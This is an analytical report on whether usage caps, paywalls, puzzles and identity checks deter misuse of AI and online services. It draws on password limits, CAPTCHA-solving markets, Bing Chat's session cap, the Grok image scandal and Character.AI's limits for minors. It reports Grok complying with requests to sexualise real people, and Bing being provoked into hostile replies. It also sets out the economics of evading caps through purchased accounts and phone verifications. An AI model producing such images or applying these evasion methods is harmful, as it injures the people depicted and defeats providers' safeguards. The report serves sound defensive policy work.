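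Google, Pornhub, Ahmia and Twitter's trial all used an algorithm or a list of banned terms to decide who saw a warning. In this respect the warnings resemble content safeguards more than usage caps, and people can evade both warnings and content safeguards by rewording what they type. An AI provider that can recognise a harmful request can also refuse it. A warning is more useful when the provider is unsure, because a refusal would turn away innocent users whom the classifier misjudged, while a warning would only delay them by a few seconds.

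A warning might also be more credible from an AI company than from a dark web search engine. Ahmia cannot plausibly threaten to identify anyone, but an AI provider often has a customer's payment details and a record of their queries. The honeypot experiments suggest that a reminder of this could deter some people, although those who opened accounts with false details would have less to fear.

Automated users never read a prompt. When a program sends a query through an API, the answer goes back to the program, so there is no screen on which to ask anyone to reconsider. Even if the provider required a confirmation with every query, the operator could supply it with a line of code. Prichard and colleagues removed bots from their data because they wanted to know how people respond.

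If a person had to spend two seconds on a prompt before sending each of the dating-app network's 2.36 million messages, the prompts alone would take about 1,300 hours. The studio's software could confirm them all with almost no delay. An AI agent that works through a web browser can at least read a warning, but the person who might have had second thoughts is not there to see it.

Jahn and colleagues suggest that prompts make fake accounts harder to run, and they propose short quizzes on a site's rules before users can share a post. Current models could easily pass such a quiz. Friction burdens a program only if it costs the operator money, for example by using computing time.

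## What has computer security learned from making abuse more expensive?

Programs can guess passwords, send spam and open accounts all day, so security engineers have long looked for obstacles that the people running them can't avoid. They have limited the number of guesses, required computing time, set puzzles meant to require a human, and asked for proof that a user has a particular phone. Researchers have calculated or measured how much each obstacle burdens attackers and legitimate users.

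### Limits on password guesses

A limit on password guesses adds no work for a user who types the right password. Someone who gets it wrong several times in a row has to wait or go through a recovery process. The limit works because every guess has to pass through the website, which can count the guesses and stop checking them.

Even a weak password is then hard to guess, as Florêncio, Herley and Coskun show in *Do Strong Web Passwords Accomplish Anything?* (2007). Suppose a bank uses six-digit PINs and locks an account for 24 hours after three wrong guesses. In ten years an attacker can make

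3 × 365 × 10 = 10,950 guesses

which is about 1.1% of the million possible PINs.

But an attacker often doesn't care whose account it is. If the bank has ten million customers, about ten of them share each PIN. An attacker who makes one random guess at every account can expect to get into ten, and no account records more than one failure. The number of guesses needed per break-in is

*UP*/*N*

where *U* is the number of possible usernames, *P* the number of possible passwords and *N* the number of real accounts. If the attacker has a list of valid usernames, *U* equals *N* and the answer is simply *P*, or a million for six-digit PINs. Florêncio and colleagues therefore suggest longer usernames, which customers can safely write down. If the bank used nine-digit numbers and only 1% of them belonged to customers, an attacker without the list would need 100 million guesses.

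Attackers now commonly use password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* gives Microsoft's estimate that spraying and other bulk guessing make up more than 97% of attacks on users' identities. That figure is a share of attacks, most of which fail.

A website can also count failed logins by network address. Florêncio and colleagues describe a wait that doubles after each failure and exceeds a year after 25. An attacker would then need 400,000 machines to make ten million guesses in a year. Buying that many would be ruinously expensive, but hijacking them would be much less so.

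Guessing limits are only a minor inconvenience to legitimate users unless someone triggers them deliberately. An attacker with the usernames of a broker's 30 million customers could lock them all out for a day with 90 million wrong guesses. To prevent this, Florêncio and colleagues suggest counting wrong guesses separately for IP addresses from which the owner has logged in before.

*Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* (2025), from the US standards body NIST, requires federal agencies to disable an account's password after at most 100 consecutive failed logins. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a lucky guess against the trouble of recovering an account. A successful login normally resets the count, so the limit doesn't cap total guesses. If the owner logged in once a day, an attacker could make 99 guesses between logins and try 36% of all six-digit PINs in ten years. NIST requires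 a password used on its own to have at least 15 characters, which makes those extra guesses very unlikely to succeed.

A website can't limit the number of guesses once an attacker has stolen its file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses on another computer. A password has to withstand about a million guesses made through a website but 100 trillion made offline, according to figures reported in Slashdot's *Passwords*. The website can store passwords in a form that makes each guess slower to test, as NIST requires. Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot found in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* that offline guessing was a threat in only a minority of the breaches reported at the time.

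### Proof of work for email

Spammers send from their own accounts or from hijacked computers, so limits on failed logins don't stop them. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed requiring senders to use some computing time for each message. They wanted to deter bulk mail without making friends pay to email each other.

Senders must solve a puzzle that is moderately hard to solve but easy to check. Solving a thousand puzzles must also take about a thousand times as long as solving one, or bulk senders would spend less time per message.

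1. The sender's computer combines the message *m*, the time *t* and the recipient's address *d*. It then applies a hash function *h*, which turns any text into a short and unpredictable number.
2. It solves the puzzle by computing *y* = *f*(*h*(*m*, *t*, *d*)), which might take ten seconds.
3. It sends *y* along with the message and the time.
4. The recipient's computer checks *y*, perhaps in a hundredth of a second, and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date.

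A sender can't reuse a solution, because the puzzle depends on the recipient and the time. Dwork and Naor's scheme also let users exempt a list of regular correspondents, and let approved bulk mailers pay a trusted agent who knew a secret shortcut.

In a later and better-known version called hashcash, the sender looks for a number that makes the hash begin with *n* zeros in binary. Finding one takes 2^*n* hashes on average and checking it takes one (Cook 2018, *What is proof-of-work?*), so each extra zero doubles the average work for the sender.

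Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how long a computer would have to spend solving a puzzle for each email to deter spam. They estimated that in mid-2004 people sent 25 billion legitimate emails a day and spammers sent 47 billion. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which they assumed would be exempt. If each puzzle takes *C* seconds, a computer that runs all day can send at most 86,400/*C* emails.

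They first supposed that spammers buy their own computers. Each cost about $1 a day: 50 cents for the hardware, 25 for electricity and up to 25 for the connection. A spammer who ran 100 of them and wanted to earn $100 a day had to make another $1 from each. The going rate was about 0.005 cents a message, but spammers had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return if puzzles made spam scarce. With about 0.003% of messages leading to a sale, an advertiser paying 0.1 cents a message would spend $33.33 per sale, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. So a spammer could cover costs and wages with

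$2 ÷ $0.001 = 2,000 messages a day

To hold each computer to that number, a puzzle has to take 86,400/2,000 = 43.2 seconds.

Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic that spammers would hijack other people's computers, so the computing time would cost them almost nothing. The puzzle then has to limit directly how many messages they can send. Reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email means limiting it to 250 million messages a day. If spammers control a million computers, each can send only 250 messages a day, so a puzzle has to take 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes.

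Laurie and Clayton compared both limits with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider on one weekday.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit as a multiple of average legitimate use | 8 | 4 |
| Customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
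| Customers over the hourly equivalent | 5% | 13% |

The limit of 2,000 is 33 times the average of 60. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles then available took four times as long on slow machines, which reduces the multiple to about eight. The paper prints the two hourly percentages in the wrong order.

The hourly figures probably overstate the harm, because a computer left on could keep solving puzzles after its owner had finished writing. The daily figures may understate it, because they count customers rather than messages. A few customers sent far more than the rest, so the puzzles could have stopped a much larger share of legitimate mail than of customers.

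On these numbers, the six-minute puzzle would cut spam by more than 99%. It would almost certainly reduce spam by a larger proportion than legitimate mail and so count as a safeguard. Laurie and Clayton still considered the burden on legitimate senders unacceptable. The best commercial filters of the time already let through only about six spam messages for every 100 legitimate ones, without making anyone wait.

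CircleID, an internet industry site, reports that Camp and Liu later proposed combining the puzzles with a reputation system that tracks which computers have sent legitimate mail. It also reports that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked computers had made the original scheme unusable. Clayton had not changed his mind by 2018. In a mailing-list message quoted in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (Horsfall, 2018), he wrote that such a scheme would only "freeze out low profit-margin spam".

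### Proof of work against AI crawlers

Website operators have recently revived hash puzzles to keep out AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk for AI companies. Anubis, a free tool for this purpose, can make a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before the page loads.

People won't wait long for a web page, so the puzzle has to be quick to solve. Suppose it requires 16 zeros, or 65,536 hashes on average. An old phone that computes 100,000 hashes a second takes two-thirds of a second. A crawler on a rented computer that costs $10 a day and computes ten million hashes a second can solve about 13 million puzzles a day, at less than a ten-thousandth of a cent each. Ten more zeros would raise the crawler's cost to about 0.08 cents a page, which might start to matter, but the phone would then take 11 minutes.

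These speeds and prices are invented, but they reproduce the difficulty that Laurie and Clayton found. At the low setting, the puzzle mainly stops crawlers whose software can't run it. That can help a small website, but only until the crawlers' operators update their software.

### CAPTCHAs and the people paid to solve them

A CAPTCHA requires human attention instead of computing time. The user reads distorted letters or picks out the pictures with a bus in them, which takes a few seconds and is something programs are supposed to be unable to do.

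Spammers responded to CAPTCHAs by hiring people to solve them. To study this market for *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought solutions from eight services over about five months and signed up as workers with two of them. To avoid helping spammers, they passed each puzzle they received as workers back to the same service as paying customers.

The spammer's program copies the CAPTCHA to a solving service, a worker types the answer, and the program submits it. The median wait was 14 seconds, and all but one of the services got 86% to 89% right. Prices started at $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to 75 cents or less, as the services recruited in countries with lower wages. To locate the workers, Motoyama and colleagues sent puzzles that asked for the current time. Of the recognisable answers, 78% matched the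 time zone that covers China.

CAPTCHAs were meant to stop programs but instead cost the programs' operators a tenth of a cent each. Motoyama and colleagues argue that this cost is still useful. By an estimate they cite, spam advertising medicines earned about a thousandth of a cent per message. A spammer therefore had to send 100 messages from a new email account to recover the cost of its CAPTCHA, and lost money if the email provider closed the account sooner. The provider could save more intrusive checks, such as a code sent by text message, for accounts that sent more than 100 messages.

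The same price would matter little to someone who misuses an AI model by sending thousands of queries from one account. If the dating-app network had opened a separate account for each of its 4,700 personas, solving one CAPTCHA per account would have cost $4.70 in total. Solving one before each of its 2.36 million messages would have cost $2,360, a stronger deterrent, but hardly anybody would use a chatbot that required a CAPTCHA before every reply.

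### What AI does to tests designed for people

In 2010, paying people to solve CAPTCHAs was cheaper than writing software to do it. The owner of one solving service, who had tried automation, called it "a big waste of time." Motoyama and colleagues suppose that a solver for one new type of CAPTCHA costs $10,000 to write and is right 30% of the time. It would need about 65 million attempts to become cheaper than paying workers 50 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs solved. A website could change its puzzles long before then and make the software worthless.

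General-purpose AI models remove most of that protection. They can read distorted text and recognise objects in photographs without a new program for each type of puzzle, so changing the design no longer wipes out the attacker's investment. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *a*, each solution costs *c*/*a* on average. At a hypothetical 0.05 cents per attempt and a success rate of one half, each solution would cost a tenth of a cent, the same as the cheapest human service in 2010. Failures still carry some risk, since many forums blocked an address after five to seven wrong answers.

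Websites can make CAPTCHAs harder, but a CAPTCHA is useful only if it is easy for people and hard for machines, and few such tasks remain. Other friction that requires human attention, such as asking users to explain what a query is for, has the same problem. As models get cheaper and better, abusers pay less to pass these tests while honest users still spend the same few seconds, so the tests could end up burdening honest users more than abusers.

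### Login challenges

A login challenge asks for a second proof of identity when someone enters the right password in suspicious circumstances, such as from a new country. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) measured how well these challenges worked at Google by matching login records from February to May 2018 with information on three types of attacker. Bots try stolen or guessed passwords on huge numbers of accounts. Phishers trick people in bulk into typing their passwords on fake pages. Targeted attackers go after specific victims.

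| Challenge | Bots blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap a prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code texted to the owner's phone | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Enter a code sent to any phone | 100% | 45% | Too few cases |
| Give the account's recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
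| Give the account's phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Give the place of the last login | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

Some bots only check whether a password works and never attempt the challenge, so the first column makes the challenges look stronger than they are. The targeted column covers only 453 challenges on 214 accounts, and its figures for the recovery address and phone number have margins of error of 20 points or more.

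The text-message code was less effective against attackers who put in more effort. Bots never got past it. Phishers passed 4% of the time, probably by persuading victims to type the code into the fake page as well. Targeted attackers, who can spend more time on each victim, passed 24% of the time. They can also try again, and if each attempt had an independent 24% chance, at least one of three would succeed 56% of the time.

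Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that requiring a second proof of identity can block over 99% of identity attacks. This is consistent with Google's results, because nearly all identity attacks are bots guessing passwords in bulk. For the same reason, the figure tells us very little about how well a second proof protects against a determined person.

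Phishers failed 96% of the time when the verification code went to the account owner's phone, but only 45% of the time when it could go to any phone. An attacker can borrow, buy or hijack some phone much more easily than one particular person's. An AI provider that asks for a phone number at sign-up gets the weaker protection, because it has no earlier record of the customer and has to accept whatever number it is given.

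Challenges also hindered legitimate users. About 52% of challenged sign-ins failed in the same session, although some of those attempts probably came from hijackers. Within a week, 97% of users had got into their accounts, about the same as with passwords alone. Google could tolerate the initial failure rate because it challenged only suspicious-looking logins, so most people rarely saw a challenge. The same failure rate at every login would have made the service unusable.

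### When a cost deters abuse

Friction works best when it burdens abusers more than other users. The owner of a phone can tap a login prompt in a second, while a thief has to trick the owner or get hold of the phone. Proof of work lacks this advantage because everyone has to solve the same puzzle, and a professional spammer can buy a faster computer. A flat price per AI query has the same weakness, because it drives out whoever gains least from a query, which may be a student rather than a fraudster.

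Abusers must also be unable to use stolen money or computers. Laurie and Clayton had to make their puzzle eight times harder once they assumed that spammers hijack computers. If someone opens an AI account with a stolen card, the cardholder or the provider pays the higher price per query. A 30-day waiting period is harder to evade because a stolen card doesn't shorten it, but a criminal can still take over an account whose owner has already waited.

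Finally, a limit or charge has to apply to something the abuser needs in bulk. Password sprayers need millions of guesses but only one or two per account, so a limit on failures per account hardly affects them. Alibaba's distillation campaign needed 151 million answers. An unavoidable charge of a tenth of a cent per answer would have come to $151,000 for that campaign, but only a tenth of a cent for someone who wanted a single harmful answer.

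## What happened when caps were used against AI misuse?

AI providers have restricted use several times after their models caused harm or behaved badly. They hold the records that would show whether the restrictions worked, as Google did for its login challenges, but have published very little of this data. Most of the figures come from journalists and researchers who counted what they could see from outside.

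### Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft gave early testers access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Some soon found that it claimed to be sentient, angrily ended chats when they questioned its answers, and once pleaded for help. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* quotes Microsoft as saying that the problems arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, when the model could "be prompted/provoked" into replies outside its intended tone.

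Microsoft then capped chats at five exchanges per session and 50 per day. After the fifth exchange, users had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the conversation so that it couldn't influence later replies. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge*, the post announcing the cap, that the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

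The cap was meant to control the model's behavior, although some users were deliberately provoking it. The session limit addressed the cause directly because it kept every conversation well short of 15 questions. The benefit of the daily limit is less clear, since a user could spend all 50 turns in ten sessions, each too short to confuse the model.

Users complained, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reports that by the end of March the limits were 20 turns per session and 200 per day. The trouble had started at 15 questions, so with a limit of 20, Microsoft must have been relying on something besides the cap. It had said it was improving the model and had planned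 to test a setting that let users choose a more precise or more creative tone.

Microsoft published no count of bad replies from before or after the cap. One of its vice-presidents said the company had tested the higher limits before introducing them, so it may well have the data.

### The flood of Grok images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X (formerly Twitter). Users can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and the altered picture appears in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that this removed much of the friction in making and spreading fake sexual images of real people. Doing so used to require a suitable tool, a photo to upload, a private place to generate the image and somewhere to post it, but on X it took only one reply.

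Grok's image feature was free, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that it had daily limits. A usage cap was therefore already in place when the abuse began.

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted over 4.4 million in the nine days to 8 January. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 and estimated that Grok had posted just over three million sexualised pictures, including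 pictures of men and children. It counted any picture of a person in swimwear, so some of the people shown may have wanted the picture.

The feature had been just as easy to use in the previous nine days, so ease alone can't explain the fourteenfold increase. Millions of people learned about the feature from Musk's post, which made using it look like a joke. The daily limits did not prevent the increase, presumably because a cap on each account does little when many people each want a few images.

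### Before and after the paywall

Around 8 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. About a week later, it announced a content restriction meant to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, describes the content restriction as a response to the global backlash.

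AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, studied Grok's images before and after the paywall. Its first study, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), covered more than 20,000 images from late December and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Its follow-up, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Fontana and colleagues then collected data for five weeks in February and March, when both restrictions were in force.

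| Period | Restrictions on Grok's X account | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | Daily limits | All images | 311,762 |
| 31 December–8 January | Daily limits | All images | Over 4.4 million |
| 25 December–1 January | Daily limits | Share of images showing people in minimal attire | 53% |
| 13–14 January | Paywall, and probably some content restrictions | Share of images showing people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
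| 19 February–27 March | Paywall and content restrictions | Share of image conversations in which Grok sexualised a real person on request | About 3% |

The paywall very probably reduced the number of images. According to AI Forensics, verified users, most of whom pay for a subscription, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. The actual fall could be smaller, because some people presumably subscribed to continue, or larger, because others would have lost interest anyway. Conger and colleagues say only that the paywall significantly reduced the number.

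The ratio of images of people in minimal attire to other images improved even more clearly, falling from about 113 per 100 in late December to at most 11 per 100 by mid-January. A paywall could have contributed if subscribers had less interest in such pictures than other users, or feared that X could trace them through their payment details. But AI Forensics takes the fall as a sign of new safeguards, and Grok's later behaviour supports that. Conger and colleagues found that after the second announcement, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, a pattern that a filter on particular requests would produce but a subscription fee would not.

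X announced the content restrictions on 14 January, when the share had already fallen, so either X had introduced some of them earlier without announcing them or the paywall caused part of the fall. Neither study gives figures for the few days between the paywall and the announcement, when the paywall may have been the only new measure.

The paywall also had gaps. Tech Brew (2026) reported that people found simple workarounds within hours, and 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called it "pretty leaky". Grok's separate app still let people make pictures without a subscription. AI Forensics found far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts, on the app and website than on X.

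### What paying users went on to do

Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok, of which 51,477 contained an image that Grok had made. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these. An AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 as cases where a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the image, and excluding them lowers the figure to 2.94%.

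The 53% and 3% figures measure different things, so they don't show that abuse fell. The 53% is the share of images showing anyone in minimal attire, for whatever reason, while the 3% includes only cases with an explicit request and a real target. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. Deleted pictures could also have hidden some abuse, but even if all 1,436 missing conversations were abusive, the rate would be under 6%.

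The data show that neither measure stopped the abuse. The people making these requests were paying customers, unless they had found a workaround.

Many of their requests would also have been hard for a filter to recognise as harmful. Users asked for sheerer fabric, a different pose or a costume copied from a second photo, and the harm often lay in the combination of the request and the picture. This is one argument for caps and prices, which apply to such requests even when nobody recognises them.

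The abuse was fairly concentrated. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4% of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image. Of those 839, 669 made only one abusive request, and the other 170 made 56% of the total. The nine most active users made a fifth of the total, about 34 requests each. If a cap had held every user to one abusive image in the sample, the cases would have fallen from 1,526 to 839, a reduction of 45%. That overstates what a real cap could do, because a cap would also count harmless images, and users who reached it might give up the harmless ones first.

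A subscription also does little to deter heavy abusers, because it costs the same for one image as for a thousand. It mostly discourages people who want a single picture. A charge per image would discourage heavy users far more than people who want only one.

### The objection that a paywall sells the harmful function

Critics objected more to the principle of charging for access than to the paywall's gaps. The UK government complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, called the paywall "the monetisation of abuse". The charity accepted that charging might slightly reduce the volume of abuse and make offenders easier to trace, but it took little comfort in tracing them because few people are convicted of intimate image abuse.

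Part of this objection is moral. If a company knows that a function produces sexual images of people without their consent, charging for it means profiting from the abuse, even if the charge reduces the abuse by 78%. Blocking the function outright avoids this problem and is the better choice when nearly all of the function's uses are harmful. That applies to undressing strangers, which has no innocent uses, but not to picture editing in general.

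Another part of the objection is that a provider will be slow to remove something that brings in subscribers. X restricted the function within about a week, but by then the UK regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general had opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what X would have done without that pressure.

### Time limits for minors on companion chatbots

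Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to as friends, partners or fictional characters. Character.AI, one of the largest such services, set a time limit after pressure from regulators and public concern over deaths linked to its platform. The main worry in these cases was harm to the person chatting, so the limit was more a way to reduce exposure than a safeguard against misuse.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit in steps, according to its statement to Fortune (2025). Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that some of the heaviest users got a few more weeks of hour-long chats.

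A two-hour daily limit would not have restricted a typical user. Jones cites traffic data showing that visitors to the Character.AI website came 26 times a month and stayed about 18 minutes each time, or about 15 minutes a day. The data leave out the app and don't separate minors from adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the service, mentions reports of teenagers spending up to seven hours a day on it. The limit would have cut seven hours of use by 71%. It was much better matched to heavy users than most caps on AI models are, because the amount of use was itself part of the concern.

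The limit lasted less than four weeks for most users and served to wean them off before the ban. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that cutting teenagers off could itself lead to self-harm or suicide. The company told KQED that it had given users time to adjust and pointed them to mental health resources and other forums for teenagers.

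Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for minors with Stories, a format in which they choose how a plot develops. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes it as an attempt to keep young users on the site. Meta went straight to removing access, pausing teenagers' use of its AI characters on all its apps in January 2026 until it had built a version that would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies, according to Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*.

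Both companies eventually changed what minors could talk about and with whom, instead of how long they could talk. That makes sense when the content is the problem. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, one user describes a character that continued sexual role-play after the user said they were underage. A two-hour limit might not prevent this, since it could happen in the first ten minutes.

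But some users in the same study said that many teenagers went to the chatbots mainly for comfort, creativity and help through hard moments, and they experienced the ban as the loss of a way of coping. They wanted sensible limits and a block on sexual material, which is roughly what a time cap and a content filter would have provided.

No published figures show whether the time limit or the ban made teenagers safer. Enforcement is uncertain too. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that users could easily sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people were still getting in. Character.AI announced a new age-checking system along with the ban, but has not said how many minors it misses.

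### Caps on books and grant applications

Organisations that receive AI-written work can also cap how much they accept from each person. This avoids one weakness of a provider's cap, because the limit applies whichever model wrote the text.

In September 2023 Amazon limited its self-publishing authors to three new books a day. Writers had complained about a wave of AI-written titles, some of them sold under the names of real authors. Three a day is 1,095 a year, far more than anybody could write unaided, so the cap could restrict only people who publish in bulk. Amazon said it had seen no spike in new titles and was acting to prevent abuse. That month it also began requiring authors to tell Amazon, but not readers, when a book contained AI-generated text. If the number of poor-quality books later fell, it would be hard to tell which rule was responsible, and Amazon gave no count of AI-written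 books to measure a fall against.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's public medical research, set a much tighter limit. Since September 2025, it has accepted no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. NIH explained in its notice, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, that some researchers were submitting large numbers of applications that AI tools may have helped to write, including one who had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

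The cap cut that researcher's applications by at least 85%. NIH said that relatively few investigators had been submitting more than six applications a year, so most applicants would not notice the limit. Excess applications use up reviewers' time whether or not the ideas are any good, and a cap directly reduces that burden. NIH also knows who its applicants are, so a scientist can't easily get around the cap by applying under a second identity.

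The same notice also ruled out applications substantially developed by AI, so, as with Amazon, it is hard to isolate the cap's effect. Comparing the number of applications before and after would show how much reviewers' workload fell, but not how many of the applications no longer submitted would have been written by AI or how many good ideas were among them.

### What official guidance recommends

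Governments have put little emphasis on numerical caps. The US AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, list restricted access as a safeguard but not limits on the amount of use.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) similarly addresses who may use a model and when. One of its examples of a safety mitigation is "staging the access to the model", which could mean opening an API only to vetted users at first and admitting more people as monitoring results come in. Developers may also add caps, but under the Code their mitigations should withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. A cap that anyone can escape by opening a second account would not meet that standard.

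xAI has signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. As AI Forensics points out, that committed the company to identifying risks from non-consensual intimate images. Signing is voluntary, although the EU's AI Office can open an investigation on the basis of such commitments.

### The missing experiment

No AI provider has published a controlled test of whether a cap reduces misuse. A provider could run a simple one by randomly assigning new accounts to a high or low cap, then comparing confirmed misuse and ordinary use in the two groups. Twitter tested its prompt about offensive replies in a similar way.

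Misuse is rare, so the test would have to be large. Suppose one account in 1,000 misuses the model and the lower cap would reduce that by a fifth. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.001 + 0.0008) / (0.001 − 0.0008)² ≈ 353,000 accounts

where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for those two percentages. The largest AI services have enough users for this many times over. A harder problem is that a determined abuser might hold accounts in both groups, or move to a new account after reaching the lower cap. The provider would then have to count misuse by person as far as it could, or the low-cap group would look better than it was.

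In an emergency, a provider has a good reason not to run a test with a control group. X, for example, could not decently have let half its users keep digitally undressing strangers for the sake of comparison. But providers also sometimes change their ordinary limits because of cost or capacity. If they made those changes for some accounts a few weeks before others, they could measure the effect on misuse without exposing anyone to a risk the providers had not already accepted.

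## How far do multiple accounts defeat a cap?

A usage cap usually applies to each account, so a person who opens ten accounts gets ten times the allowance. Computer scientists call this the Sybil problem, after a book about a woman said to have many personalities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the name in the context of computer networks with no central operator, where each computer has to determine on its own whether the others are separate.

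In a network with no trusted authority to vouch for identities, computers can test one another by setting tasks that use up a resource, such as computing time. Douceur showed that a participant with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest one can still pass as about ρ participants at once. If the tests take place at different times, one machine can take them one after another and pass as any number of participants. Suppose a service makes each new account solve a puzzle that takes an old phone a minute. A computer 100 times as fast can open 100 accounts in that minute and 144,000 in a day.

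An AI provider is a central authority that issues every account, but that doesn't mean it knows who is behind each one. Email addresses are practically free, phone numbers and payment cards cost a little, and convincing identity documents cost more. So how well a cap works depends on the price of an extra account and how much use an abuser gets from it.

### The cost of a larger allowance

Suppose an abuser wants *V* queries a day and the cap allows *c* per account per day. The abuser needs *V*/*c* accounts at a price of *p* each. If an account lasts *L* days on average before the provider bans it, the abuser also has to buy *V*/(*cL*) replacements a day. Over *T* days, the accounts cost

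*C* = *p* × (*V*/*c*) × (1 + *T*/*L*)

The table applies this to an invented abuser who wants a million queries a day for 90 days.

| Price per account | Daily cap | Days before a ban | Accounts bought | Total cost | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | 100 | 10 | 100,000 | $26,000 | $0.29 |
| $0.26 | 50 | 10 | 200,000 | $52,000 | $0.58 |
| $0.26 | 100 | 5 | 190,000 | $49,400 | $0.55 |
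| $4.93 | 100 | 10 | 100,000 | $493,000 | $5.48 |

Over a long campaign, the cost per query approaches *p*/(*cL*), the price of an account divided by the number of queries it delivers before the ban. Motoyama and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for CAPTCHAs, in which a spammer had to send 100 messages to recover the cost of opening an email account.

Halving the cap or halving the time before a ban raises the abuser's costs by almost the same amount, but a cap of 50 also restricts every programmer who needs 100 queries a day. Faster bans affect only the accounts that the provider suspects, though some of those will belong to innocent people.

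### What phone verifications cost

Many online services require new users to enter a code sent to a phone, and vendors sell those codes on an open market. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks prices for more than 500 platforms, using data from some of the largest vendors. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

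The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Even an expensive SIM card can be used for hundreds of platforms, so vendors spread its cost over many sales. Unless a provider treats countries differently, an abuser can buy numbers from the cheapest country it accepts, so strict rules in Japan do little to protect a provider that also accepts British numbers.

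Prices also depend on the platform. A verification averaged $0.08 worldwide for Meta and $1.02 for WhatsApp, where other users can see the phone number and its country. If a WhatsApp account can start 150 new chats a month and lasts one month, the $1.02 verification adds about 0.7 cents to the cost of each chat. A mass mailer who earns half a cent per message would lose money at that rate, but could still profit if each account lasted a year.

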